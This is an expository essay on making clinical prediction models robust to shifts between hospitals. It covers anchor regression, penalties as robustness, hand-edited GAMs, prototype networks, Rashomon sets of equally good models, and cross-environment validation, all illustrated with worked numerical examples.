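Suppose two hospitals of equal size want to predict how long patients stay after surgery (Y) from how long they waited for it (X), both measured in days above or below average. Waits are a day shorter than average at one hospital (v = −1) and a day longer at the other (v = 1). Frail patients also wait longer, because they need more preparation, but nobody records frailty (U). It averages zero at each hospital, and its average square is 1. If each extra day of waiting adds a day to the stay and frailty adds more on top, then

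$$X = v + U, \qquad Y = X + U.$$

A model that predicts bX has the residual (1 − b)v + (2 − b)U. The first part is the hospital's average, so anchor regression minimizes

$$(2-b)^2 + \gamma\,(1-b)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b = \frac{2+\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

At a new hospital where waits differ from the average by v days, the expected squared error is (2 − b)² + v²(1 − b)², which is the same expression with v² in place of γ. Setting γ = 9 therefore gives the model with the lowest worst-case error for hospitals whose waits are up to three days from the average.

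| γ | Weight b | Error at the training hospitals | Error when v = 3 | Error when v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 100.00 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As γ grows, the weight approaches 1, the true effect of a day's wait. A model with that weight has the same error however long the waits become, but at the original hospitals its error is twice that of ordinary regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that, in systems of linear relationships, the objective equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts in the directions that the anchor already moves the data. The squared size of these shifts can be up to γ times what it was in training.

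Anchor regression does not protect against shifts in other directions, and it can increase the error they cause. If the average squared frailty rose from 1 to 4 at the two original hospitals, the error of ordinary regression would rise from 0.50 to 1.25, while the error of anchor regression with γ = 9 would rise from 0.82 to 3.25. Ordinary regression used the wait partly as a clue to frailty, and anchor regression gave up most of that information. The right choice depends on whether hospitals are more likely to differ in their waits or in how much their patients' frailty varies.

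### Penalties as protection against errors in the inputs

A modeller with data from only one environment can still guard against inputs that might be wrong by a limited amount. *Robust Regression and Lasso* proves that Lasso's penalty gives linear models this protection.

Let y be the list of outcomes for n patients and x_j the column of values for input j. Suppose a disturbance d_j can alter each column, and its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most c_j. Write r for the residuals before any disturbance. With weights w_j, the residuals afterwards are r − Σ w_j d_j. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so

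$$\Big\| r - \sum_j w_j d_j \Big\| \;\le\; \|r\| + \sum_j c_j |w_j|.$$

The worst disturbance reaches this limit. It changes every column in the direction of the residuals, with signs chosen so that each change increases the error. Minimizing the worst-case error is therefore the same as minimizing the ordinary error plus a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Lasso uses the same penalty, but it measures error by the average squared residual instead of the length of the residual vector, so it needs a different multiplier to produce the same model.

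The disturbance can represent several kinds of recording error. With 1,000 patients, a thermometer that reads 0.1 degrees high for everyone produces a disturbance of length 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2. A single entry wrong by 3.2 degrees produces a disturbance of the same length. A limit of 3.2 for each column covers either error in every column at once, as long as the outcomes stay the same.

The budgets can also incorporate expert knowledge. At Hospital A, 135 patients have the X-ray flag, so a budget of √135, about 11.6, would let the disturbance erase the flag for all of them. The best response is to give the flag no weight. A much smaller budget for oxygen could keep the oxygen reading in the model. A single budget of 11.6 for every column would eliminate the low-oxygen column too, because only 100 patients have low oxygen. Setting the budgets separately requires someone to know that the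 use of portable X-rays is liable to change.

The shape of the disturbance determines the penalty. *Characterization of the Equivalence of Robustification and Regularization in Linear and Matrix Regression* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2018) identifies when protecting against a disturbance is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty and when it isn't. If all the columns share one budget, for example, the penalty is the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is closely related to the ridge regression penalty. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) proves a similar result for support vector machines, a type of classifier. None of these penalties limits the number of rules, and the derivation above gives no reason to expect such a limit to protect against anything.

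### Correcting a relationship by hand

An expert can also inspect a finished model and change it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example, a model of deaths from pneumonia. Another team had studied the same patients in the 1990s, and one of its methods learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The team could delete the rule, but it couldn't find similar patterns inside its most accurate model, a neural network, so it judged the network too risky to use.

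Caruana and colleagues used a GAM with some interactions between pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a large collection of decision trees (AUROC 0.857 versus 0.846). It learned the same thing about asthma, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk. But a clinician could see each of these as a separate term and set it to zero or redraw it without altering the rest of the model.

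Such an edit removes a dangerous prediction but does not supply the right one. Suppose 5% of the asthma patients die with immediate intensive care, 20% would die with ordinary care, and 10% of comparable patients without asthma die. The model learns 5%, and setting the asthma term to zero raises its prediction to 10%, which is still half the true risk under ordinary care. If no asthma patient in the records had ordinary care, the clinician cannot estimate the 20% from those records alone and needs other evidence.

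Whether 5% is a mistake also depends on what the model is used for. A hospital that wants to forecast deaths under its current practice should keep the asthma term as it is, because editing it would make the forecasts worse. The relationship is wrong only when the hospital uses it to decide who gets the treatment that produced it.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model could be less effective than editing the asthma term. If the records also list inhalers, the new model can learn that inhalers lower the risk. But clinicians will tend to notice only surprising curves. If treatment halves the risk from some other condition, that condition's curve still slopes in the expected direction, so nobody has a reason to question it.

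### Strong and moderate interpretability by design

The pneumonia model has named inputs that a doctor can reason about, whereas a model that reads mammograms takes pixels as input. Grote distinguishes two kinds of interpretability by design. In the strong kind, the whole model is simple, like a regression or a decision tree. In the moderate kind, the model combines a deep network with more interpretable components. He doubts that the strong kind can replace deep networks where they perform extremely well, as they do on many medical images, and considers the moderate kind more promising.

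His main example is the breast-lesion network by Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*. It follows part of a radiologist's reasoning by first classifying the edge, or margin, of a lesion as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (spiky):

1. A standard image network, VGG-16, converts the area around the lesion into a grid of 196 patches.
2. The model compares every patch with 11 prototypes, which are patches from training images with known margins. It averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype.
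3. It combines those averages into a score for each of the three types of margin.
4. A formula with three weights converts the margin scores into a probability of cancer.

Barnett and colleagues began with an earlier prototype network that was accurate on their validation images but relied on parts of the image with no medical relevance. To build expert knowledge into the model, they asked a radiologist to mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 images and added a penalty for prototypes that responded anywhere else.

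On 78 test images from the same hospital system, the model's AUROC for margins was 0.951, compared with 0.947 for an unrestricted VGG-16. Its AUROC for cancer was 0.84. The preprint also reports that VGG-16 reached 0.87 for cancer, which is the comparison with an unconstrained network that Grote thought was missing. Radiologists, who had more information, reached 0.91. With only 75 images, the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so using only the margin could lower the AUROC substantially or not at all.

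The penalty shifted the model's strongest responses toward the lesion. About 94% fell within it, compared with roughly half for the earlier prototype network. A stricter measure, which counts only the part of the margin that the radiologist marked, gave 41%.

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested whether this carried over to images from Emory University and from iCAD, which makes cancer-detection software. They also retrained VGG-16 because the earlier version had a bug. They measured attention as the share of a model's strongest responses that fell within a box around the lesion. For VGG-16, they calculated this using Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that produces a heatmap of the regions that most influence a network's output.

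| | Duke (training site) | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin AUROC, prototype model | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Margin AUROC, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Attention, prototype model | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Attention, VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The prototype model kept using the lesion but classified it much less accurately, so using the right part of the image was not enough to make the model robust. Its worst result was slightly below VGG-16's, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

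One possible reason is that the lesions themselves looked different. All of the Emory images came from Hologic machines, whereas 63 of the 78 Duke test images came from GE machines, and a different machine can alter the pixels of the lesion as well as the background. Another is that radiologists often disagree about margins. A single radiologist labelled the margins at Duke, so the same lesion might have received a different label at Emory. The cancer labels came from biopsies, and the models' AUROC for cancer fell less than their AUROC for margins, by an average of 0.12. This is consistent with differences in labelling causing part of the drop.

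Even the simple final formula is less transparent than it looks. Its weights are −16 for a circumscribed margin, −10 for an indistinct one and +6 for a spiculated one. Barnett and colleagues read a high indistinct score as a sign that the lesion is benign, but Moffett and colleagues say that indistinct margins moderately increase the likelihood of cancer.

### Training a network away from a known distraction

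While the prototype model learned where to look from the radiologist's marks, *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) teaches a network what to avoid. It trains two networks together, one to predict the label, such as a dog's breed, and the other to predict a confounder, which here means a potential shortcut such as the background. At each step, it produces a Grad-CAM heatmap for each network and penalizes the first for relying on the same regions as the second.

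Medina and colleagues tested this on the hard version of the Spawrious benchmark, which shows each breed against two backgrounds in training and different ones in testing. The best version of eX2L was 66.3% accurate on its worst combination of breed and background. Ordinary training reached 54.9%, and DANN, the best competing method on this measure, reached 55.4%.

The improvement is large but uncertain, because it comes from three runs with standard deviations of about 9 percentage points for both eX2L and DANN. Three of the five ways tested for measuring the overlap between heatmaps did worse than ordinary training. With a more modern network, eX2L's lead over Group DRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8. Group DRO also did better than eX2L on the easy version of the benchmark and tied with it on photographs of celebrities.

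The method requires a label for the confounder on every training image and roughly doubles the training time. It also assumes that the confounder occupies a different part of the image from what the network should recognize. In the celebrity photographs, the networks had to predict hair colour without relying on gender, but the regions showing the two overlapped. A new mammography machine would pose the same problem if it changed how the lesion itself appears.

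Medina and colleagues present eX2L as evidence that interpretability can improve robustness. But the finished classifier is still a deep network, and a heatmap shows which parts of an image it uses, not how it uses them. Grote raises a related doubt about moderate interpretability in general, asking whether building an attention map into a network's last layers makes its explanations any more robust or faithful than adding one afterwards.

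### Conflicts with other goals

People may want other properties from a model besides robustness, and a restriction that helps with one can harm another. Binkyte and colleagues explain these conflicts by describing each goal as a requirement that the model's behaviour stay the same when something changes. That something is the environment for robustness, a protected characteristic such as age for fairness, and whether one person's records are in the training data for privacy. An explainable model should ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones.

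The goals conflict when a restriction blocks more than it needs to. Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients. Age affects hospital readmission through a laboratory result, which they consider a legitimate reason for predictions to differ by age, and through insurance type, which they consider unfair. An imaging artefact varies by hospital but has no effect on readmission. When they tried to make the model fairer by penalizing every difference in predictions between age groups, it lost accuracy because it made less use of the laboratory result. It also relied more on the artefact as a shortcut.

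Their alternative uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, to arrive at a sparse model with only two inputs, the laboratory result and the hospital. This model scored best of five methods on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. But a method that combined Group DRO with altered copies of the data scored best on robustness, which they measured at a hospital left out of training.

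The four wins are less impressive than they sound. A model that leaves out insurance cannot respond to it, which guarantees a perfect fairness score. Perfect explainability is also guaranteed, because the score measures reliance on the two inputs the graph allows. Leaving out insurance also helps with privacy, since the test was whether an attacker could infer a patient's insurance. And no other method received the hospital as a direct input. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call the simulation a proof of concept.

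The robustness result is more informative because it shows that a true cause may still be useless in a new environment if nobody has observed what it does there. Hospital policy does affect readmission in the simulation, so the hospital belonged in the graph. But policy raised readmissions at the two training hospitals and lowered them at the third, which data from the first two could not have shown. Invariant causal prediction would also have difficulty with these data if it could not use the hospital as an input, because the residuals would differ between hospitals whichever other inputs it used.

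### When the causes are uncertain

All these methods need information that data from a single environment don't contain. Binkyte and colleagues accept this and cite Locatello and colleagues (2019), who showed that a learner cannot recover the separate factors behind a set of observations without further assumptions.

Extra environments help only if the unstable relationship varies between them. Suppose all three hospitals had used the portable X-ray machine as Hospital A does. Patients with the same oxygen reading and the same flag would have had the same risk everywhere, so the set containing both inputs would have survived. Invariant causal prediction would still have left out the flag, because oxygen alone would have survived too. But a modeller who chose the most accurate surviving set would have included the flag, and the model would have failed at the first hospital to use the machine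 for every patient.

Invariant risk minimization extends the search for stable relationships to neural networks by looking for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training environment. Binkyte and colleagues cite a proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) that the method can fail to find the best stable model when there are too few environments. Its results were erratic in experiments by Medina and colleagues, where accuracy in the worst group rose from 25.1% to 64.6% on coloured digits but fell from 54.9% to 35.2% on the hard dog benchmark.

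Experts can supply some of the missing information, but they may disagree about a causal graph, and an error in the graph makes the model ignore the wrong things. Grote points out that medical knowledge is typically incomplete. Many diseases have no known biomarkers, and it can be hard to tell whether a relationship is causal or coincidental. Prototypes work well for breast lesions because radiologists agree on which features to examine, even if they disagree about particular cases. For a disease without established criteria, a radiologist would not know which part of the image to mark.

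## Keeping many equally good simple models

A modeller who can't tell from the data or from an expert which relationships will last can put off choosing by keeping several simple models that perform about equally well. The collection of all such models is called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi, 2025) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with first describing the phenomenon, in 2001.

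A modeller starts with a class of models F and an objective, obj(f), which is usually the error on the training data plus a penalty for complexity. If f̂ is the model with the lowest objective and ε is a small tolerance, the set is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : \mathrm{obj}(f) \le \mathrm{obj}(\hat f) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Hsu and colleagues say that the tolerance, ε, typically corresponds to a loss of 1 to 3 points of accuracy. Suppose a hospital compares five rule lists using an objective that adds a penalty of 0.01 per rule, and sets ε to 0.02. If the best list has an objective of 0.200, the limit for keeping a list is 0.220.

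| Rule list | Share of mistakes | Rules | Objective | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.170 | 3 | 0.200 | Yes |
| B | 0.190 | 2 | 0.210 | Yes |
| C | 0.160 | 6 | 0.220 | Yes, exactly at the limit |
| D | 0.205 | 2 | 0.225 | No |
| E | 0.150 | 8 | 0.230 | No |

List E makes the fewest mistakes but has too many rules. If the hospital dropped the penalty, the limit would be 0.150 + 0.02 = 0.170, and the members would be A, C and E. Some researchers instead set the tolerance as a percentage of the best objective. With the penalty restored, a 5% tolerance would leave only A and B.

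Real sets are much larger, and listing them takes a lot of computation. TreeFARMS, the method that Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, finds every small tree within the tolerance. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) improves on this by producing the best trees first, so a user who runs out of time still has them. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report that their approximate method regularly recovers almost the whole set with orders of magnitude less time and memory.

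### Why a simple accurate model often exists

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set is a sign that an accurate model of a simpler kind exists. They measure the set's size by the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in the class that belong to it.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the set matters. Suppose the set contains 1% of a large class of models, and 500 models in that class are simple enough to read. If those 500 were scattered through the class at random, the chance that none of them was in the set would be 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%.

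A firmer argument uses distance, because simple models aren't really scattered at random. If every model in the large class has a simple model within a small distance that makes nearly the same predictions, then any set containing all the models within that distance of one model must contain a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a packing argument of this general kind.

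The ratio is hard to measure for most classes, but comparing how well standard machine learning methods perform is an easy way to get a hint of its size. In the experiments of Semenova, Rudin and Parr, most methods performed similarly when the set was large, and accurate sparse or interpretable models existed in those cases. They therefore suggest running several standard methods first. If a neural network, boosted trees and logistic regression perform similarly, the harder search for a very small model is more likely to succeed.

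Later work by Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, traces large sets of near-optimal models to noise in the outcomes. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so flexible models overfit. A modeller who notices the overfitting moves to a simpler class, where a larger fraction of the models are near the best. The researchers proved that this fraction grows as the depth of decision trees decreases, and found the same pattern for trees and linear models on 19 datasets.

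Noise can also bring models' error rates closer together. At Hospital A, the X-ray rule is wrong about 5.5% of patients and the oxygen rule about 8%, so a tolerance of 0.02 excludes the oxygen rule. If clerks record the wrong outcome for a random 10% of patients, the expected error rates become 14.4% and 16.4%, which puts the oxygen rule just inside the limit. The recording errors shrink the measured gap between the two rules, even though the oxygen rule predicts no better than before.

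Not every set of equally good models is large, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* notes that extremely small ones are easy to construct. More data can also shrink a set. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) distinguishes statistical multiplicity, which diminishes as data accumulate, from structural multiplicity, which persists without different data or further assumptions. For example, if two thermometers always agree at Hospital A, the multiplicity is structural because data from more patients there would not distinguish between them.

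The simple model may still not be robust, because the existence argument concerns only error in the environment that supplied the data. At Hospital A, the simple, accurate model is the X-ray rule. Because of underspecification, no one can tell from Hospital A's records which of the equally good models would fail elsewhere.

### Switching models after a failure

Hsu and colleagues propose keeping the alternative models in reserve. When an audit, a complaint or monitoring reveals a problem, the institution replaces its model with another from the set, which avoids the delay of retraining. They call this reactive robustness.

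It works only if the replacement makes different predictions on the cases that went wrong. Let S′ be the altered data, L the share of mistakes on them, and H the share of cases on which two models disagree. Then

$$|L_{S'}(f) - L_{S'}(\hat f)| \le H_{S'}(f, \hat f).$$

If an attack raises the current model's error to 70%, a replacement that disagrees with it on 10% of the attacked cases still has an error of at least 60%.

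The move to Hospital B, where every patient has the X-ray flag, has the same structure. Suppose the hospital kept both rules. They now disagree about 900 of its 1,000 patients. The oxygen rule is right about 860 of those and wrong about the other 40, so switching to it reduces mistakes from 900 to 80.

For linear models, the angle between two lists of weights determines how much an attack on one model harms the other. If an attacker moves every case a distance η directly against the best model, a second model with weights of the same overall size loses only η cos θ of its margin, where θ is the angle between the two. At 60 degrees it loses half as much as the model under attack, and at 90 degrees it loses nothing. A model that puts all its weight on thermometer A is at 90 degrees to one that puts it all on thermometer B, although their predictions match whenever the thermometers agree. An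 attack on the first alters only A's readings, so the second is unaffected. Two models that use thermometer A with different thresholds are at an angle of zero, so switching between them offers little protection.

Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on six tabular datasets, including COMPAS and loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. They used TreeFARMS to list decision trees with a depth limit of five, at tolerances from 0.01 to 0.04. Average set sizes ranged from about 100,000 trees for diabetes to 1.5 million for bank marketing, with roughly 847,000 for COMPAS. They then changed each input by up to 0.1 to make the best tree err, and scored the other trees on the altered records.

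Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary data generally withstood the attack better. The rank correlation was positive for all six datasets and above 0.7 for four of them. It was weaker for bank marketing and for Adult, an income dataset. In those two, some trees did well under attack despite making exactly the same predictions as the best tree on ordinary data.

Disagreement on ordinary data is therefore an imperfect guide. With yes-or-no outcomes, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. At Hospital A, the X-ray and oxygen rules disagree on 12.3% of patients, close to the maximum of 13.5%, but this gives little sign that they will disagree on 90% of patients at Hospital B.

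An attacker who learns of the switch can also attack the replacement tree. The researchers attacked each tree separately on COMPAS, FICO and a credit default dataset by changing one yes-or-no entry per record, and accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for all but one tree.

Attacking several trees at once was harder. Hsu and colleagues built sets of trees from samples of 100 cases and searched for changes that would defeat up to ten very different trees together. As the number of targets grew, the attack did less damage to the best, worst and average performance among the trees. Their search took exponential time, so this protection depends partly on nobody finding a faster method.

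The researchers also ran an experiment on animal photographs, with ten networks that first identify concepts and then use them to name the species. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. It reduced the targeted network's accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same altered images. Switching to one of them would recover about a third of the lost accuracy on average. All ten share an underlying image processor, which may explain why the attack also reduced the other nine networks' accuracy so much.

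For small networks on simpler datasets, a larger pool of models generally contained a more robust one. But the loss limit for these pools was 30% to 80% above the best loss, so the models were equally good only in a loose sense.

### How much the set changes when the data do

Hsu and colleagues' theorem on covariate shift limits how far a model can fall behind the best one, and it applies to every model in the set. The theorem requires that no group's share of the population differ by more than ε/4 between the two environments. Each model's error therefore changes by at most ε/4, so the gap between any model in the set and the best model grows by at most ε/2.

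For example, if ε is 0.04 and 30% of patients at one hospital are over 75 but 32% at the next, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The set might still survive, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The move from Hospital A to Hospital B is far outside this range, since the share of patients with the X-ray flag rises from 13.5% to 100% and the risk for patients with the same readings also changes.

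An appendix considers the opposite case, in which the inputs keep the same distribution but their relationship to the outcome changes. For linear models with squared error, it proves that at least one model is in both environments' sets if the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\sigma_{\min}}}{(b-a)\,C}.$$

Outcomes lie between a and b, C is the greatest possible length of the input vector, and σ_min measures how much the inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. With one input that is always 1 or −1, outcomes between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01, the distance can be as large as 0.2. With two identical thermometers, σ_min is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when it does apply, the shared model is halfway between the two environments' best models, so a modeller with data from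 only the first environment wouldn't know which model was the shared one.

Small changes to the training data cause less trouble. If K of the n cases change, each model's error moves by at most K/n, so every member of the original set belongs to the new one at a tolerance of ε + 2K/n. Replacing ten of Hospital A's 1,000 patients requires 0.02 of extra tolerance. This is how the set can be stable when a sparse learner is not. One unusual patient can make Lasso jump from thermometer A to thermometer B, but the change in each model's average loss is small, and a modeller who kept both would hardly notice. (Xin and colleagues prove a related result for removing a group of cases.)

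To test this, Hsu and colleagues altered up to 6% of the cases in four datasets by deleting some, duplicating others and flipping the outcomes of about half the duplicates. Every original tree stayed in the set at the wider tolerance, as the theorem requires. That tolerance isn't demanding after a 6% change, because 2K/n is then 0.12 and the tolerance has grown from 0.03 to 0.15. The researchers also report that over 80% of the trees remained after a 6% change, which must refer to the original tolerance.

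### What published models reveal about the data

A hospital might want to publish its reserve models so that others can check them. Each small tree reveals little about the patients in the training data, but several together reveal more. To measure how much, Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 records at a time, then ran DRAFT, an attack that reconstructs training data from a collection of trees, on up to 200 trees.

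The reconstruction was more accurate when the trees differed more from one another. The differences that stop an attack on one tree from working on another also give the attacker new information about the patients. The sparsest tree on its own revealed less than the densest, but a large group of sparse trees revealed more than an equally large group of dense ones.

The researchers compared reconstruction error with the accuracy of the best available tree after an attack that changed one entry per record. For each one-point drop in reconstruction error, accuracy under attack rose by about two points on COMPAS and about one point on FICO.

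They also suggest a rule for how many trees to disclose. Disclosure stops when reconstruction error has fallen 35% below the dataset's baseline, or earlier if extra trees have mostly stopped improving robustness. The rule allows two trees for COMPAS, four for FICO and twelve for diabetes. The 35% threshold is illustrative, and the reconstructions used samples of 100 people, so these counts may not suit a hospital with thousands of records.

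Hsu and colleagues distinguish this kind of leakage from revealing whether a particular person was in the training data, a risk they argue is small because one person barely changes the set of good models. That is reassuring for most models, but a tree at the edge of the tolerance can enter or leave the set when one record changes. Anyone who had the complete set and everyone else's records might be able to exploit that.

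Keeping the models private avoids most of this drawback, and Hsu and colleagues recommend holding a diverse set internally and limiting disclosure. But outsiders can't inspect the private models, which removes part of the reason for using interpretable models.

### Searching the set for a robust or fair tree

A modeller can also search the set before anything goes wrong. In *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, Hsu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a search could replace methods designed to make a model robust, fair, stable or private. They listed the near-optimal sparse trees for several high-stakes tabular datasets and scored them on seven measures. The set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the specialized methods on the measure in question.

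This is good evidence that choosing a more robust or fairer tree can reduce accuracy only slightly. But the study looked at each property separately, so the most robust tree need not be the fairest or the most stable. The result is also only about which trees the set contains. Finding the right one requires measuring the property that matters, and the original hospital's records aren't enough to measure error at a new hospital.

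A search this large can also pick a tree that scored well by luck. Suppose 100,000 trees are all 60% accurate at a new hospital, and a modeller tests each on 200 patients there. If their results were independent, the best would score about 75%. Near-optimal trees resemble one another, so the best score would overstate accuracy by less than that, but the modeller would still need to check the chosen tree on new patients.

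### When having alternatives doesn't help

The hospital will switch models only after someone notices that the current one is failing. A jump in the error rate from 8% to 90% would be obvious after a few patients. Detecting a rise from 8% to 12% takes about 320 patients with known outcomes, if the hospital wants an 80% chance of catching it and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The hospital also needs known outcomes to choose the replacement, unless someone understands what caused the failure.

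Disagreement between models in the set can give an earlier warning. The X-ray and oxygen rules disagree about 12.3% of patients at Hospital A and 90% at Hospital B, and staff could see this before they knew any outcomes. They would then know that something had changed, but not which rule to trust.

The hospital could instead let several models vote all the time, which requires no detection. Hsu and colleagues prove that if an attack fools each model with probability at most p, below one half, and the failures are independent, it fools a majority of k models with probability at most

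$$\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^{k}.$$

For eleven models and p = 0.2, the bound on the vote's failure rate is about 9%. If the models' failures can have a correlation of 0.5, the corresponding bound stays above 47% however many models vote. That bound is not useful when a single model already fails at most 20% of the time.

Models that rely on the same shortcut fail together. At Hospital A, "portable X-ray", "portable X-ray and age over 20" and "portable X-ray or oxygen below 70%" could all be in the set. Hundreds of these variations would make the set look large without adding a model that works at Hospital B. With a tolerance of 0.02, the set would exclude the oxygen rule. A modeller could widen the tolerance to 0.025 to include it, but would have reason to choose that number only if they already distrusted the X-ray flag.

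In a healthcare case study, Jain, Wang and colleagues (*Allocation Multiplicity*, 2025) found a related problem. When qualified patients outnumber places, many allocations can be equally useful, but the Rashomon set may not reflect that range. One reason they give is that structural biases can lead every equally good model to rate some qualified people as inherently risky. Switching between those models would not help people whom they all rank low.

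The reserve models also have to remain understandable. *Navigating Model Multiplicity in Interactive AI Systems* notes that a preference for simplicity can't choose between models of equal complexity, and that exploring the outputs of a whole set can be daunting. At one minute per tree, the COMPAS set would take about 588 days to read without a break. A hospital could reasonably ask its doctors to learn two or three models that rely on different measurements, but someone would have to pick them from hundreds of thousands. After a switch, doctors would need to stop using the old model's reasoning, and two patients with identical records could get different predictions because one arrived before the switch and the other after it.

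## Choosing and testing how complex a model should be

A hospital that keeps several models in reserve still has to decide how complex they should be. Lin and colleagues recommend starting with a very simple model, adding complexity a little at a time, and keeping an addition only if it also reduces error in environments not used in training.

### A ladder of models

Their suggested sequence starts with the mean, which gives every patient the same prediction. It then moves to a linear model, a GAM, a model with a few interactions, tree or kernel methods, and finally more flexible learners. At each step, the modeller learns which curve, threshold or interaction produced the improvement. For example, if a GAM predicts length of stay better than a straight line, its plot will show the bend in the age curve that explains the improvement, and someone can ask whether other hospitals are likely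 to have the same bend.

Starting with a complex model, before trying simpler ones, makes it easy to overrate. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) compares elaborate modelling pipelines with regressions on a single feature. For the median outcome, the pipelines were only very slightly better. For some outcomes, the one-feature regression was among the candidates and would have beaten the selected pipeline, but chance variation made a weaker candidate look best. In another case, a regression that added the child's height at age 9 to the single feature nearly matched the winning pipeline.

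Choosing too simple a model is also a mistake. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that both overfitted and overly simple models tend to be inaccurate at other hospitals.

de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*, turn the climb into an algorithm:

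1. Start with a model that has no inputs.
2. Add one candidate term, which may be an input, a curve or an interaction. Fit the model to every environment except one and measure its error in the one left out. Repeat until each environment has had its turn.
3. Combine those errors into a single score, and do the same for every other candidate term.
4. Keep the term with the best score and return to step 2. Stop when no term improves the score.
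5. Fit the chosen model to all the data.

They intend this for a short list of candidates that clinicians and earlier studies already support, not for a search through thousands of variables.

### Holding out whole environments

The result depends on how the modeller combines the errors in step 3. Suppose a modeller trains three models on records from several hospitals, fixes them, and tests them at three others. The table gives the percentage of patients that each model gets wrong. (The hospitals and numbers are fictional.)

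| Model | Hospital D | Hospital E | Hospital F | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| GAM | 9 | 11 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Boosted trees | 6 | 8 | 19 | 11 | 19 |

The boosted trees have the lowest average error, and the linear model has the lowest worst-environment error. Compared with the linear model, the trees make 6 fewer mistakes per hundred patients at Hospital D and 5 fewer at Hospital E, but 5 more at Hospital F. A modeller who expects most future hospitals to resemble D and E would choose the trees. The linear model would suit someone who can't rule out a hospital like F and would find a 19% error unacceptable.

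De Jong and colleagues offer a compromise that scores each model by

$$\lambda \times \text{average error} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{spread of the errors},$$

where the modeller picks λ in advance. They estimate both quantities with a meta-analysis, a method for pooling results that allows for chance variation within each environment. Using the ordinary standard deviation as the spread gives 1.0 for the linear model, 3.6 for the GAM and 7.0 for the trees. With λ at 0.5 the linear model has the best score, and with λ at 0.9 the trees do. At 0.75 the GAM wins narrowly, with 9.9 against 10.0 for each of the others. Setting λ to zero would be unwise, because a model that is equally bad everywhere has no spread at all.

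Worst-environment error needs careful handling because it comes from only one environment. If Hospital F supplied 500 patients and the linear model and the GAM made different predictions for 10% of them, the 95% interval for the difference between their errors would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so we could not tell which model was better there.

With many small environments, the worst result is partly due to chance. *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models* (Takada, Nijman and colleagues, 2021) evaluated models of heart failure across 225 general practices in England, an example described in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. If a model's true error were 10% in each of 225 practices, and each practice supplied 100 patients, the worst practice would typically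 show an error of about 19%. This is why Lin and colleagues ask for the uncertainty in performance differences as well as the error in each environment.

They also ask researchers to report calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Calibration can be good on average but poor in individual studies. For example, de Jong and colleagues predicted deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in 10,014 patients from 11 studies, using three yes-or-no inputs: a history of cancer, a difference in calf size and recent surgery. When they held out each study in turn, the model's calibration was almost perfect on average, but patients with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 24% in one study and about 4% in another. (These figures convert the reported errors in log-odds.) The model was therefore far from robust, despite having only three inputs.

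The researchers then considered ten additional terms, including age, sex and a blood test. Six ways of combining the errors selected four different models. The researchers caution that no current method can reliably estimate variation between environments from fewer than ten environments, so the spreads calculated above from three hospitals are only illustrations.

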